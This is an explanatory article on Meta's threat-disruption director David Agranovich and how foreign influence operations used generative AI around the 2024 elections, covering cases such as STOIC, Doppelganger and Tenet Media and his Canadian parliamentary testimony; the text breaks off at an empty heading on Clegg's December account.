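# David Agranovich on foreign interference and AI in the 2024 elections

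## Agranovich's job at Meta and what the company expected in 2024

David Agranovich is a former US national security official who directs threat disruption at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2024, when the United States, India and many other countries held national elections, he was one of the people who explained to reporters and legislators what Meta knew about influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. Many of the questions concerned generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. He said, roughly, that foreign operators were using it, but crudely, and that Meta's existing defences still worked. How much that answer covers depends on what his teams look for and what Meta had told the public to expect before 2024.

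Agranovich worked for the US government before joining Facebook in 2018. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *Evidence* (2024), the transcript of a Canadian hearing, he worked on Russian interference and finished as director for intelligence and director for Russia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A speaker's profile, Warsaw Security Forum's *David Agranovich*, also lists senior posts at the Defense Department dealing with Russian counter-intelligence, organised crime and corruption. The Asia Times named him as a co-author of Facebook's review of influence operations between 2017 and 2020. He still held the job in March 2026, when he spoke for Meta as director of global threat disruption about scam centres in Southeast Asia in Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts*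 (2026).

Agranovich told the Canadian committee that he coordinates work across Meta to identify, disrupt and deter hostile activity, including hacking, spyware, cyber-espionage and influence operations. He divided the company's strategy into three parts. Specialists investigate the most sophisticated operations, the company publishes and shares what they find, and engineers use the findings to build automated detection at scale.

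### How an investigation runs

Meta calls the influence operations it removes coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. To meet Meta's definition, people must work together to distort public discussion in pursuit of a strategic aim, and fake accounts must be at the core of what they do. A coordinated foreign political campaign can therefore fall outside the definition if the people in it post under their own names.

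Meta's investigations begin with leads from inside and outside the company. Its automated systems catch some operators early. In 2023, they quickly disabled two Facebook Pages that posed as independent news outlets. The people behind the Pages rebuilt the same brands with other fake and duplicate accounts, and Meta's investigators then removed the second batch and found links to employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Facebook (2018) described how FireEye, a cybersecurity firm, had alerted it that July to a network from Iran, and how its own staff then found and removed more accounts. Police and intelligence agencies, academics and journalists also send tips.

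The investigators work outward from the first few accounts, looking at how accounts interact and at technical traces that link them. The public record of one Chinese network of 4,789 Facebook accounts, which Meta removed in 2023, gives some idea of these signs. The accounts posed as Americans, used names and profile pictures copied from elsewhere on the internet, and connected through proxy addresses in the United States. Some used the same name and picture on X. Their operators had pasted text from X into Facebook without removing "RT", X's abbreviation for a repost.

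Identifying who runs a network is a separate and harder problem. In 2018 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, set out four kinds of evidence: apparent political motive, coordination with known actors, similarity of method, and technical forensics. He thought a company should not make claims about political motive, because it lacks an intelligence service's sources. He also warned that methods can be copied. When Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts that July, it had found that one of the Pages once had as an administrator a known account of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the 2016 interference. Stamos still declined to say who was responsible. Facebook removed the Pages and accounts anyway, because Meta does not need to know who broke the rule to enforce it.

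Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security at the time, said that investigators prefer to keep watching a capable adversary while they are still learning about it, and to act when they stop learning anything new. A risk to someone's physical safety overrides this preference. An approaching election may lead them to remove an operation sooner, or to wait so that the operators have less time to regroup before the vote.

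In a takedown, Meta removes the whole network of accounts, Pages and groups at once, which makes it harder for the operators to carry on from whatever is left. It then describes the case in its public Adversarial Threat Report, which was quarterly in 2024 and later became semiannual (Meta, 2026). Meta also shares technical indicators, such as web domains and account names, with security teams at other firms, either directly or through a public repository on GitHub. Agranovich said in October 2024 that the repository held more than 7,000 indicators. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security that public sharing matters because operations often target very small companies that may have no security team. After a takedown, Meta keeps watching for the same operators to return.

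### Why behaviour and not content

Meta judges CIB cases by how the accounts behave, not by whether their posts are true or which side they favour. Goldstein (2024) writes in *Old Meets New in Online Influence* that CIB networks break the rules by using fake accounts to pose as people they are not, whatever they post. This approach predates the worry about foreign interference. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits* (2021), an article in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, traces it back to spam detection.

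The 4,789 Chinese accounts show why it helps to judge accounts rather than wording. They copied posts by real American politicians of both parties, including Nancy Pelosi and Matt Gaetz, so a fake account's post could be identical to a politician's. A rule about wording would have to remove both posts or neither, but looking at the accounts distinguishes them. Meta's security staff also worried about the opposite error, in which a platform mistakes a citizen's sincere opinion for a bot's output and suppresses it.

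The same reasoning underlies Meta's confidence about AI. Before an influence operation posts anything, its operators have to acquire, disguise and coordinate accounts, and each step leaves traces that better images or more fluent text do not erase. AI-made images have sometimes exposed a network.

But the rule leaves out a good deal, including deepfakes that real people post under their own names. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show someone saying or doing what they did not. Posting one without a fake account or hidden network is not CIB. Meta's security staff acknowledged in 2023 that AI material from authentic political groups and other domestic voices falls into a "gray" area where people disagree about what to permit. They cited a Polish party that had reportedly used AI-made audio against its opponents during an election campaign.

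Posts of that kind fall under other rules, which do consider content. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* that the company removes material that breaks its general standards, such as those on voter interference, whether a person or a machine made it. Independent fact-checkers can rate a video as altered, and Meta may then show it to fewer people. From the start of 2024, advertisers had to disclose certain realistic AI-made or digitally altered material in political advertisements. In February 2024, Clegg added that Meta would label AI-made images when it could detect industry-standard markers in them. For video and audio, he announced only a feature that let users declare their use of AI, which does little to stop someone who means to deceive.

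When Agranovich said in 2024 that Meta's defences were holding, he was talking about covert networks, a much narrower claim than saying Meta could cope with deepfakes. Meta has kept the two kinds of rule separate. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) again bases action against CIB on deception and coordination, regardless of the narrative.

### The forecast of November 2023

Meta published its expectations for the election year in its *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report*, written by security and communications staff Ben Nimmo, Nathaniel Gleicher, Margarita Franklin, Lindsay Hundley and Mike Torrey. Agranovich was not an author, though his statements in 2024 were similar. The report named Russia, Iran and China, in that order, as the three most frequent sources of foreign coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB).

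The order reflects a running total since 2017, but the trend in 2023 looked different. Meta had taken down five Chinese networks aimed at foreign audiences that year, more than from any other country. It had taken down only two between 2017 and November 2020. Nimmo and colleagues called this the most notable change since the previous US presidential election. Most of the Chinese campaigns had failed to build a real audience.

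Russian operators had spent nearly two years mainly trying to weaken international support for Ukraine. Doppelganger, a persistent Russian operation known for its fake news websites, showed signs of a wider aim. It had set up new sites about domestic politics in the United States, France and Germany, with names such as "Spicy Conspiracy" and "50 States of Lie". Iran had produced fewer new operations, though Meta had recently disabled a handful of Iranian Instagram accounts that posed as a conservative American news outlet.

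Meta expected that if relations with China became an election issue, Chinese operators would probably turn to that debate. It also expected Russian interference to increase the more that politics in Europe and North America focused on support for Ukraine. These forecasts are sensible, but they commit Meta to very little, because the report doesn't name any particular election as a likely target or estimate the scale of interference.

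Nimmo told reporters that foreign operators would probably exploit real parties and debates rather than write their own material, according to The Record's *Russian and Chinese interference networks are ‘building audiences’ ahead of 2024*. The report also predicted that operators would leak hacked or forged documents and spread across many smaller platforms and their own websites, where one company's takedown would do less damage. It predicted more "perception hacking" too, in which operators exaggerate a campaign's power so that fear of it causes the harm. Russian and Iranian operators had tried this in earlier US elections, claiming their campaigns were big enough to swing the result when the evidence showed they were small and ineffective.

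The authors were fairly calm about generative AI. Covert networks had been using it for years, mostly to create faces. More than two-thirds of the CIB networks that Meta took down in 2022 had accounts with profile pictures probably made by generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator. AI-made video and audio were rarer. Spamouflage, a sprawling Chinese operation, had used AI-made newsreaders and, in a video aimed at Canadians, probably an AI-made voice, but almost no real users responded.

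The dangers they did see mostly concerned volume and speed. Generative AI would let operators produce more convincing material faster, including for audiences whose language and culture they did not know, and it could make "leaks" easier to forge. It would also help defenders. Meta had begun to train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on its content rules, and in early tests they were better at identifying violations than some of its existing systems. Meta was also using them to remove harmless posts from human review queues, which gave reviewers more time for the rest.

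Nimmo and colleagues concluded that generative AI was unlikely to upset the balance. First, investigators find networks through their behaviour, which synthetic content does not conceal. Second, capable operators had always had enough content but struggled to get real people to pay attention. The second reason seems stronger, because the first rests on the networks Meta found, which would not include any good enough to escape its investigators.

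Many people outside the company were more alarmed. Clegg had noted that more than two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and convincing voice imitations were by then cheap to make. In January, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, an American political consultant arranged automated phone calls in which an AI-made copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged voters there not to take part. The episode added to fears of AI deception, but it was outside the work of Agranovich's teams because it involved no foreign state or network of fake accounts.

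### The halt in government tips

Meta entered 2024 without one of its sources of leads. In CyberScoop's *Ahead of 2024 election, Meta worries about lack of information*, Gleicher, the company's head of security policy, said that the US government had stopped sharing information about foreign operations in July 2023. He would not discuss the government's motives. Lawfare, citing NBC, noted that the FBI had also stopped passing such information to social media companies.

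The timing points to a court case. On July 4, 2023, a federal judge in Louisiana restricted several agencies' contact with platforms, ruling in a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressing them to censor lawful speech. The judge expressly exempted warnings about national security threats and foreign attempts to influence elections, the Sun Journal reported, so The Record overstated the order's reach in saying it prevented intelligence sharing. The Supreme Court had also suspended the restrictions by the time Meta spoke up. Officials seem to have held back out of caution. FBI director Christopher Wray told senators that October that the bureau had changed all its dealings with the companies to avoid running afoul of any court.

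How much this mattered depended on the adversary. Gleicher told reporters that Meta had become much better at catching operations that states run from its own platforms. But a few sophisticated actors plan and coordinate elsewhere, and he told CyberScoop that Meta's investigators might not learn of those campaigns until the last minute. Before the 2020 US election, tips from law enforcement had led the company to three operations, from Russia, Mexico and Iran. Meta's behavioural detection cannot find an operation that is still being prepared elsewhere, because there is no behaviour on its platforms to observe.

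## What he told reporters from May to August 2024

Agranovich briefed reporters on May 29 and August 15, 2024, as Meta released two quarterly Adversarial Threat Reports he had co-written. The May report contained the company's first example of a covert network using AI-written text since chatbots became popular in late 2022. By August, less than three months before the US election, Meta had more examples and a firmer forecast of what Russian operators would do.

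### The May briefing

On May 29 Agranovich said that Meta's existing defences "appear to be effective". He said influence operations were not using generative AI in "terribly sophisticated ways", though he expected the networks to adapt. Silicon UK's *Meta Finds Facebook Propaganda Network Using Generative AI* also quotes him as saying that Meta had seen no "novel Gen AI-driven tactics" that would impede its work. The *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), published the same day, contains almost the same sentence, so this was probably an agreed company position.

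According to Reuters' *Meta identifies networks pushing deceptive content likely generated by AI*, Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said AI might let operators make content faster or in larger amounts, but "it hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them". Executives on the call added that they had not seen AI-made pictures of politicians realistic enough to pass for photographs.

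The report described six new networks. AI-made profile photos were routine by then, and only two of the six had used AI for much else.

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran one of the operations. Its fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens in the United States and Canada. They praised Israel's military actions in Gaza, criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and warned Canadians about "radical Islam". They commented under the posts of news organisations and US lawmakers, where an audience already existed, and linked to the operation's websites. Meta judged that AI had probably written some of these comments. Many had nothing to do with the post above them, and real users often replied that they were propaganda.

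The rest of the operation used older methods. STOIC probably bought accounts from account farms, which create fake profiles in bulk, and seemed to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. It kept replacing the accounts that Meta's automated systems disabled. Meta eventually banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Meta's investigators began looking into the network after the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, published research on suspicious accounts on X. The "existing defences" Agranovich credited therefore included outside researchers who were studying a different platform.

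Meta could say only that the comments were "likely" AI-generated, because it could see the finished text but not the tool that wrote it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could see how its own tools were used. It announced its own ban on STOIC's accounts within a day of Meta's report, according to NBC Los Angeles, and said that the firm had used its tools to generate articles and comments, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. That makes STOIC one of the better-documented cases of AI use from this period.

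Meta had argued in 2023 that covert operators lacked attention, not content. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, similarly wrote in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that real people largely did not engage with what STOIC posted. This is a fair reading of a clumsy campaign, but it is less reassuring about later ones, because better software can fix the problem of irrelevant comments. In 2026 Meta removed another commercial network based in Israel, whose automated accounts used AI to mass-produce comments that fit the posts they answered. The comments boosted the network's own accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram, compared with some 2,000 for STOIC. It is unknown how many of those followers were real people, or came because of the comments.

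### Who pays for a campaign

STOIC is an example of influence-for-hire, in which commercial firms run covert campaigns for paying clients. Agranovich said in CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry* that such services "democratize access to sophisticated influence or surveillance capabilities" while hiding the client. A government or party without its own propaganda unit can hire a firm, and investigators who trace the accounts find the contractor rather than the client.

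Meta named STOIC but did not name a client. The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign and set aside at least $2 million for it. The ministry did not answer CyberScoop's questions.

"Sophisticated" overstates the quality of what the money bought. Marc Owen Jones, one of the researchers who first flagged the campaign, called such products "a little crude" and thought firms used AI partly to impress government buyers. But the service can still be worth something to a client even if the content is poor, because the client is also paying for deniability.

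### A Sikh movement that did not exist

The second AI case came from China. A network of 37 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, five Groups and nine Instagram accounts posed as Sikhs and promoted a fictitious activist movement called Operation K. It called for protests in New Zealand and Australia, where about 210,000 Sikhs live (McManagan, 2024, *China-based network pushed for Aust Sikh protests*). It also posted about floods in Punjab, the campaign for an independent Sikh state of Khalistan, and the killing of Khalistan activist Hardeep Singh Nijjar in Canada.

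The network used AI only to make posters, if it used AI at all. Franklin and colleagues called the posters likely AI-made in their summary, but their fuller account of the case said someone might have used ordinary photo-editing tools. About 2,700 accounts followed the Pages, and most of the engagement came from the network's own fake accounts. Investigators connected part of the network to an earlier Chinese one that had targeted India and Tibet, which gave Meta a link to known operators that did not depend on how the posters were made.

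### The August finding

By August 15, Meta had settled on the phrase "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains" to describe what generative AI gave covert operators. Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024) used it in *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* and wrote that the technology had not impeded Meta's ability to disrupt those operators. In other words, operators were making more of the same material with less work, but had not gained a new way to deceive people or hide.

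Meta knows how it detected the networks it caught, but it knows much less about how much time AI saved the people running them, so the "incremental" part of that finding is an inference from the quality of the output.

Most of the examples came from one Russian network, which ran fictitious news websites for English- and French-speaking readers. One site, Euro Top News, claimed to be a British outlet, gave OK! magazine's address as its own and used the tax number of an unconnected marketing firm. The sites published many stories that closely resembled articles from Fox News, Deutsche Welle, the Telegraph and others. Meta thought the operators had probably used AI to summarise the originals so that each copy looked new. The operators also published celebrity gossip and wikiHow articles, apparently to attract search traffic and keep the sites full.

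The operators used AI differently on each service. On Telegram they posted the summaries, and on YouTube they posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders, some of whom attacked President Biden and the Democrats for sending money to Ukraine. On Facebook and Instagram they mostly posted links. The invented journalists who signed the stories had profile photos, often made with AI, that stayed the same across platforms, so a reader who looked up a byline would find what seemed to be the same person on each.

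A small team with enough time could have done all of this, which supports the word "incremental". But the sites were still publishing when Meta released its report, because Meta can remove accounts but not other people's websites.

### Doppelganger's pictures of wine glasses

The other examples came from Doppelganger, which copies the websites of real news outlets and tries to lead social media users to the copies. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and traced it that December to two Russian companies. According to a US affidavit quoted in DFRLab's *US catches Russia red-handed attempting to manipulate 2024 presidential election* (2024), the entities behind it are under the "direction and control" of Russia's presidential administration.

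In one example from 2024, a fake account submitted an ad to run in France, asking what happens if you escape from stress with a glass of wine. The operators tried the same text several times with different pictures of a wine glass, probably made by AI. Meta blocked the ad before anyone saw it. A user in France who clicked would have reached a copy of the website of Sciences Humaines, a magazine, with an article claiming that the French were drinking too much because President Macron planned to send soldiers to Ukraine. Anyone elsewhere, including most investigators, would have reached a page of nonsense.

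AI could supply Doppelganger with new pictures for its ads. A campaign that submits thousands of ads needs a steady supply, because software can recognise a picture that a platform has already blocked. Doppelganger also appeared to use AI to write and translate posts. But the images had obvious defects, and the operators were careless in other ways. They broke up words to get past filters, writing "U. kr. ai. n. e", and often told readers to click on a link they had forgotten to include.

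Franklin and colleagues took this decay as a sign that enforcement was working, since Doppelganger still used clean text and direct links on other services. They conceded that enforcement by those services might have pushed the operation in different directions there. The operators also kept coming back, and Meta removed more than 5,000 further accounts and Pages between May and August. Meta had reported in May that the operators had stopped sharing links on its apps, but by August they had started again at a lower rate.

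In its August report, Meta said Doppelganger may have gained more from being noticed than from persuading anyone, which is known as perception hacking. Meta asked journalists not to overstate such campaigns without evidence of impact. The advice was sensible, though Meta also had an interest in people believing that operations on its platforms had little effect.

### What Meta expected before the US vote

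The August forecast was easier to test than the one from November 2023. Meta now expected Russia-based operations to support US candidates who opposed aid to Ukraine and to criticise those who favoured it. The operations might blame economic hardship in the United States on the aid, portray Ukraine's government as unreliable, or amplify people who already held pro-Russian views.

The reasoning was a simple extrapolation from past Russian operations. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they had covered many subjects, from culture wars to their operators' business interests. Since then, most had focused on the war, whoever ran them. Russia was also still the largest source of the networks Meta had removed since 2017, with 39, ahead of Iran with 30 and China with 11.

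Agranovich told reporters that campaigns often try to "amplify messaging from real people" and "then tap into their audiences", according to the Anchorage Daily News. He was referring to politicians, journalists and influencers. An operation that does this doesn't have to find its own followers, which most of the networks in these reports failed to do. He also said covert operations were relying more on outside contractors and experimenting with AI to develop fake personas.

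Meta's rule depends on fake accounts, so it is hard to apply when an operation recruits real people. One Russian network had apparently recruited people in Armenia to make videos for a brand called the Agora Expert Club. If the recruitment happens by email or in person, Meta may see only a real person posting what looks like a sincere opinion. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that such links were hard to identify, and The Record's *Meta warns of troll networks from Russia, Iran ahead of US elections* called this one of the most significant challenges facing the company. It is a stronger reason to doubt Meta's defences than any of the AI examples.

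Agranovich also commented on staff losses at X. These affected Meta because the same operators often worked on both platforms. STOIC and the network behind Euro Top News, for example, both had accounts on X. Meta can send another company a list of suspicious accounts, but that company needs staff to act on it.

### Followers and money

Meta published the size of each network it removed. The table compares the STOIC network with the four Russian networks in the August report, each listed under a firm or brand that Meta linked to it.

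| Network | Facebook / Instagram accounts | Pages | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC | 510 / 32 | 11 | 500 | 2,000 | none listed |
| IMA Digital | 76 / 11 | 30 | 3,800 | 1,850 | $77,000 |
| Euro Top News | 20 / 9 | 14 | 300 | 1,800 | $2,800 |
| Ukrainian European Front | 43 / 0 | 85 | 32,000 | none listed | $35,000 |
| Ruposters | 12 / 3 | 32 | 23,000 | 280 | $41,000 |

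The network linked to IMA Digital, a Moscow marketing firm, targeted Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Its Pages and Instagram accounts had 5,650 followers between them, or fewer if some people followed on both platforms. Dividing $77,000 by 5,650 gives about $13.60 per follower. The same calculation gives about $1.30 for Euro Top News and $1.10 for the Ukrainian European Front, a fictitious group that pretended to support Ukraine while undermining it. It gives about $1.80 for Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, not counting the roughly 18,500 members of its Facebook Groups.

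These audiences were small, and some were smaller than their follower counts. The Ukrainian European Front's followers included fake accounts in Brazil, which its operators had probably paid for. Operations with more accounts did not necessarily reach more people. STOIC had by far the most accounts but nearly the fewest followers, partly because Meta kept deleting its accounts and the firm kept buying more.

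Follower counts are a poor measure of how many people saw something, though. Advertisers pay to show a message to people, most of whom will never follow the Page. At $5 per thousand views, a figure chosen only for illustration, $77,000 would buy more than 15 million views. Meta did not publish the actual number. Follower counts also leave out people who read STOIC's comments under a news story or visited Euro Top News through a search engine.

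The Ukrainian European Front also promoted real-world stunts, including coffins placed by the Eiffel Tower, which French reporters covered. Meta could not confirm that the people behind the network had staged these events. The table doesn't include people who read that coverage, and it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The people behind the network may still have been active in 2026, when Meta found overlaps between it and a new Russian network with about 64,600 Page followers.

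Spending is also a bad predictor of audience. In the same two reports, a Vietnam-based firm spent about $1.2 million on ads, mostly in a campaign against Qatar, but its Pages had 38,000 followers. A network in Bangladesh, linked to people associated with the governing party and a non-profit, had 3.4 million followers and spent about $60.

According to the reports, outsiders supplied the first lead for three of the five networks in the table: DFRLab for STOIC, journalists at Le Monde for the Ukrainian European Front, and the FBI for Ruposters. The FBI's tip suggests that at least some of the information-sharing that had stopped in July 2023 had resumed.

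### The Patriots Run Project

The August report included one American operation aimed at Americans. The Patriots Run Project presented itself as a grassroots movement with chapters in states such as Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. It urged "real conservatives" to run for office as independents against what it called the "uniparty", and gave them step-by-step instructions.

Meta removed 96 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, 12 Groups and three Instagram accounts. The operators had apparently acquired the Facebook accounts from Bangladesh. Many began with AI-made profile photos, and their owners posted about local sports teams and restaurants to seem like residents. Meta found links to people associated with RT Group, a US-based entity that it did not connect to the Russian broadcaster RT.

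The network had spent about $50,000 on ads. Its Pages had about 1,700 followers, its Groups 1,200 members and its Instagram accounts 2,300 followers. Franklin and colleagues wrote that Meta had removed the network before it could build an audience among real communities. That may be true, but the project needed to find only a handful of candidates.

The Associated Press's *A secretive group recruited far-right candidates in key US House races* identified recruits in several states, some of whom first encountered the group through Facebook. In Iowa, Joe Wiederien submitted well over the 1,726 signatures he needed to challenge a Republican who had won by roughly 2,000 votes in 2022. He withdrew after Republicans convinced him that the group had tricked him. The reporters traced parts of the effort to Democratic consulting firms. The House Democrats' campaign committee said it had no knowledge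 of the effort.

In October, the Associated Press article *Independent in key House race suspends campaign* put the number of House and Senate races at eight or more. Thomas Bowman, a recruit in Minnesota, had just called himself a "pawn" and suspended his campaign, too late to take his name off the ballot.

Meta said its own investigation found the network, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based watchdog, had published a report on the Pages in June. Lutey credits the institute with identifying 14 states where the project was recruiting. Facebook took the Pages down after the report came out, but by then the operatives were already working to get their recruits onto ballots.

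## His parliamentary testimony and Meta's account after the US vote

On October 10, Agranovich gave his fullest public account of foreign interference in 2024 when he testified to the Canadian House of Commons public safety committee. In the eight weeks since his August briefing, Meta had blocked a group of Iranian hackers and banned the Russian broadcaster RT. US prosecutors had also accused RT employees of secretly funding an American media company, and the committee held the hearing because of that accusation.

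### Iranian hackers on WhatsApp

On August 23 Meta announced that it had blocked a small cluster of WhatsApp accounts whose operators posed as technical support for AOL, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. The operators had approached political and diplomatic officials and other public figures in Israel, Palestine, Iran, the United States and Britain, including people associated with the Biden and Trump administrations. Meta's *Taking Action Against Malicious Accounts in Iran* (2024) attributes the accounts to APT42, an Iranian group known for phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). According to Michigan Public's *Meta takes down more accounts tied to Iranian hackers* (2024), the group is affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had also sent phishing emails to people connected with Trump, Biden and Kamala Harris.

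Meta learned of the hacking attempts when some of the targets reported the messages to WhatsApp. It found no evidence that the hackers had got into anyone's account, and took the reports as a sign that the attempts had failed. That inference is reasonable for the people who reported the messages, but anyone who believed them would have had no reason to report them. Meta also warned law enforcement and the presidential campaigns.

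Phishing can supply an influence operation with documents to leak, though it is not an influence operation in itself. The worry was timely because, as The Record reported, the FBI was already investigating an alleged hack of Trump's campaign, which the campaign blamed on Iran.

### RT's money and Tenet Media

On September 4, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* alleges that RT put nearly $10 million into a Tennessee company that made videos for American audiences. Prosecutors did not name the company, but witnesses at the Canadian hearing identified it as Tenet Media.

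RT allegedly sent the money, which made up nearly 90% of the company's bank deposits, through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The payment notes often described purchases of electronics, and the note for one $318,800 payment mentioned an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor, while Afanasyeva used invented names to direct the posting of hundreds of videos. After gunmen attacked a Moscow music venue in March 2024, she asked one of the company's founders to blame Ukraine and the United States. The company's nearly 2,000 videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone, and it also posted on Instagram. Both defendants were at large, and prosecutors had not proved the charges in court.

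Tenet was a harder case for Meta than STOIC or Doppelganger. According to the indictment, the people using false identities gave instructions inside the company, while viewers saw real commentators. The money moved through banks, where Meta could not see it. When Franklin and colleagues warned in August that Meta struggles to detect this kind of recruitment, RT had allegedly been making payments for about ten months. The scheme, as prosecutors described it, did not depend on AI.

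Meta announced on September 16 that it was banning RT, the state media organisation Rossiya Segodnya and related entities from its apps worldwide for "foreign interference activity". The Kremlin's spokesman said Meta was discrediting itself, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta bans Russia state media outlets over "foreign interference"*. Russia had blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, so the ban mostly affected audiences elsewhere.

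Two days later Clegg appeared before the US Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Mark Warner, thanked Meta for the ban and said he hoped the committee's interest had helped bring it about. Warner also said that the "massive AI interference" people might have expected had not appeared so far, though he thought the real test would come closer to the vote (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, told the senators that AI had not yet brought a "sea change" in attacks. Agranovich's view of AI was therefore common by the time he testified.

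### The testimony of October 10

The Canadian committee voted on September 19 to hear evidence about Tenet. The Logic's *Parliamentary committee to ask Big Tech's Canadian heads to testify* names Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, among the planned witnesses. Agranovich joined her by video link. They shared an hour with four witnesses from TikTok, YouTube and Google, which left him little time to develop his answers.

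Agranovich began his testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security with Meta's three-part strategy of investigation, disclosure and automated detection. He said Meta had taken down and disclosed more than 200 covert operations that operated from 68 countries and in at least 42 languages. It had also disabled more than two billion fake accounts in 2024, over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, and Agranovich did not say how many of them were linked to foreign interference.

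He then said investigators were seeing operations across countries rely more on private firms, gain attention from uncritical media coverage, and use generative AI "with little impact on our investigative capabilities". The claim about AI concerns only Meta's investigators and leaves open whether AI helped operations reach more people or persuade them. No MP asked him about it.

Anthony Seaboyer of the Royal Military College of Canada told the same committee in the second hour of its meeting that AI did matter. He argued that Russia floods people with so much information that they stop trying to find out what is true and eventually withdraw from politics, and that AI makes this easier and faster. Both men could be right, because Meta could catch as many networks as before while people still saw more junk. Seaboyer's opening statement described a mechanism but did not measure its effect.

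### An MP posts a Tenet video

The sharpest challenge came from an MP, Mr MacDonald, who had tested two posts on his own Facebook page about three hours earlier. The first was a Globe and Mail article about a Canadian influencer's alleged dealings with a Russian media company. Facebook blocked the article because Meta had chosen to block news in Canada rather than pay publishers under the country's Online News Act. The second was a link to a video called "How Indian Scams Will Be The End of Canada" from Tenet's page on Rumble, a video site, which he was able to post without any warning.

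MacDonald also asked why Meta had removed Tenet only after the US indictment. Agranovich replied that Meta had acted because it had seen Rossiya Segodnya and its subordinate groups break Meta's rules, not because of the indictment. Those rules prohibit both foreign interference in elections and claiming to engage in it. He did not describe the evidence or explain the timing of the removal. Justin Erlich of TikTok was more direct about the timing, saying that his company had looked further into Tenet as soon as it learned of the US investigation and had then acted on what it found on its own platform.

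Agranovich added that earlier restrictions had already cut engagement with Russian state media by 94% and the outlets' posting by about 55%. Since 2022 Meta had stopped these outlets from advertising, placed their posts lower in people's feeds and warned users who clicked on their links.

If the two figures cover the same outlets and period, posting fell to 45% of its earlier level and engagement fell to 6%. The average post would then have received about 13% as much engagement as before, so most of the decline in total engagement would have come from lower engagement per post. Meta's restrictions are a plausible cause, but Russia's block on Facebook and Instagram may also have contributed by cutting off users inside Russia. Agranovich did not give the dates he was comparing.

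The figures are also of little use in answering a question about Tenet, because Meta had designed the restrictions for outlets it knew to be state-controlled, and Tenet had hidden its connection to RT. Agranovich gave no separate figure for Tenet's reach on Facebook or Instagram.

Agranovich said that when Meta began labelling RT's links, RT created hundreds of look-alike web domains to avoid the labels, and Meta's teams had to keep chasing the new domains. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever remove operators like these from the internet entirely, because they work for governments and do not need to make money. Meta's aim, he said, was to limit their audience so severely that they gave up on its apps and went elsewhere.

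By that standard, one link on one MP's page is a minor failure. It is still awkward, because the link led to Tenet's own page on a well-known site, so Meta had no new domain to discover. YouTube, by comparison, told the committee that it had removed copies of Tenet's videos from other channels as well as Tenet's own. MacDonald said his experiment made it hard to believe everything the companies were telling the committee.

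Another MP, Ms Damoff, cited the Rumble link when she proposed inviting the companies back for another hour, and the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security agreed. The committee resumed the study on October 24 with other witnesses. It is unclear whether Agranovich returned.

### What he wanted from governments

Glen Motz, a Conservative MP, asked Agranovich what governments could do without interfering with free expression. Agranovich first said he wanted governments and law enforcement to share what they knew with Meta, so that it could use the information in its own investigations. He said that the harder Meta pressed covert networks, the more they scattered across the internet and adopted methods resembling Cold War espionage, which governments and law enforcement can see better than a social media company can.

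Tenet illustrates the point, since US investigators could describe bank transfers and instructions that Facebook's data would not reveal. Canadian agencies, however, seem to have shared little with Meta. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #123 for Public Safety and National Security*, Curran said Meta had briefed Canadian agencies but had received no specific outreach from them on foreign interference in the previous 12 to 24 months.

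Agranovich also asked governments, journalists and civil society to describe these operations carefully. He said Doppelganger focused less on reaching real people than on appearing to reach them. Such organisations are often "selling a story to their bosses or their funders" as much as to their targets. A contractor can show a client a news article warning about the operation as proof of success, even if hardly anyone read the propaganda.

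This warning is more specific than Meta's about perception hacking, because it identifies who benefits from the exaggeration. It also creates a difficulty for Meta, whose strategy depends on publicity. By December the company had published nine updates on Doppelganger in 26 months. The updates help other companies block the operation's websites, and they stress its failures, but they also keep it in the news.

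Finally, he said governments could use diplomatic and financial sanctions, and could publish evidence as the United States had done with the Tenet indictment. The chair cut him off just after he began discussing the websites that Meta cannot take down and a report with recommendations about them.

### Clegg's account in December

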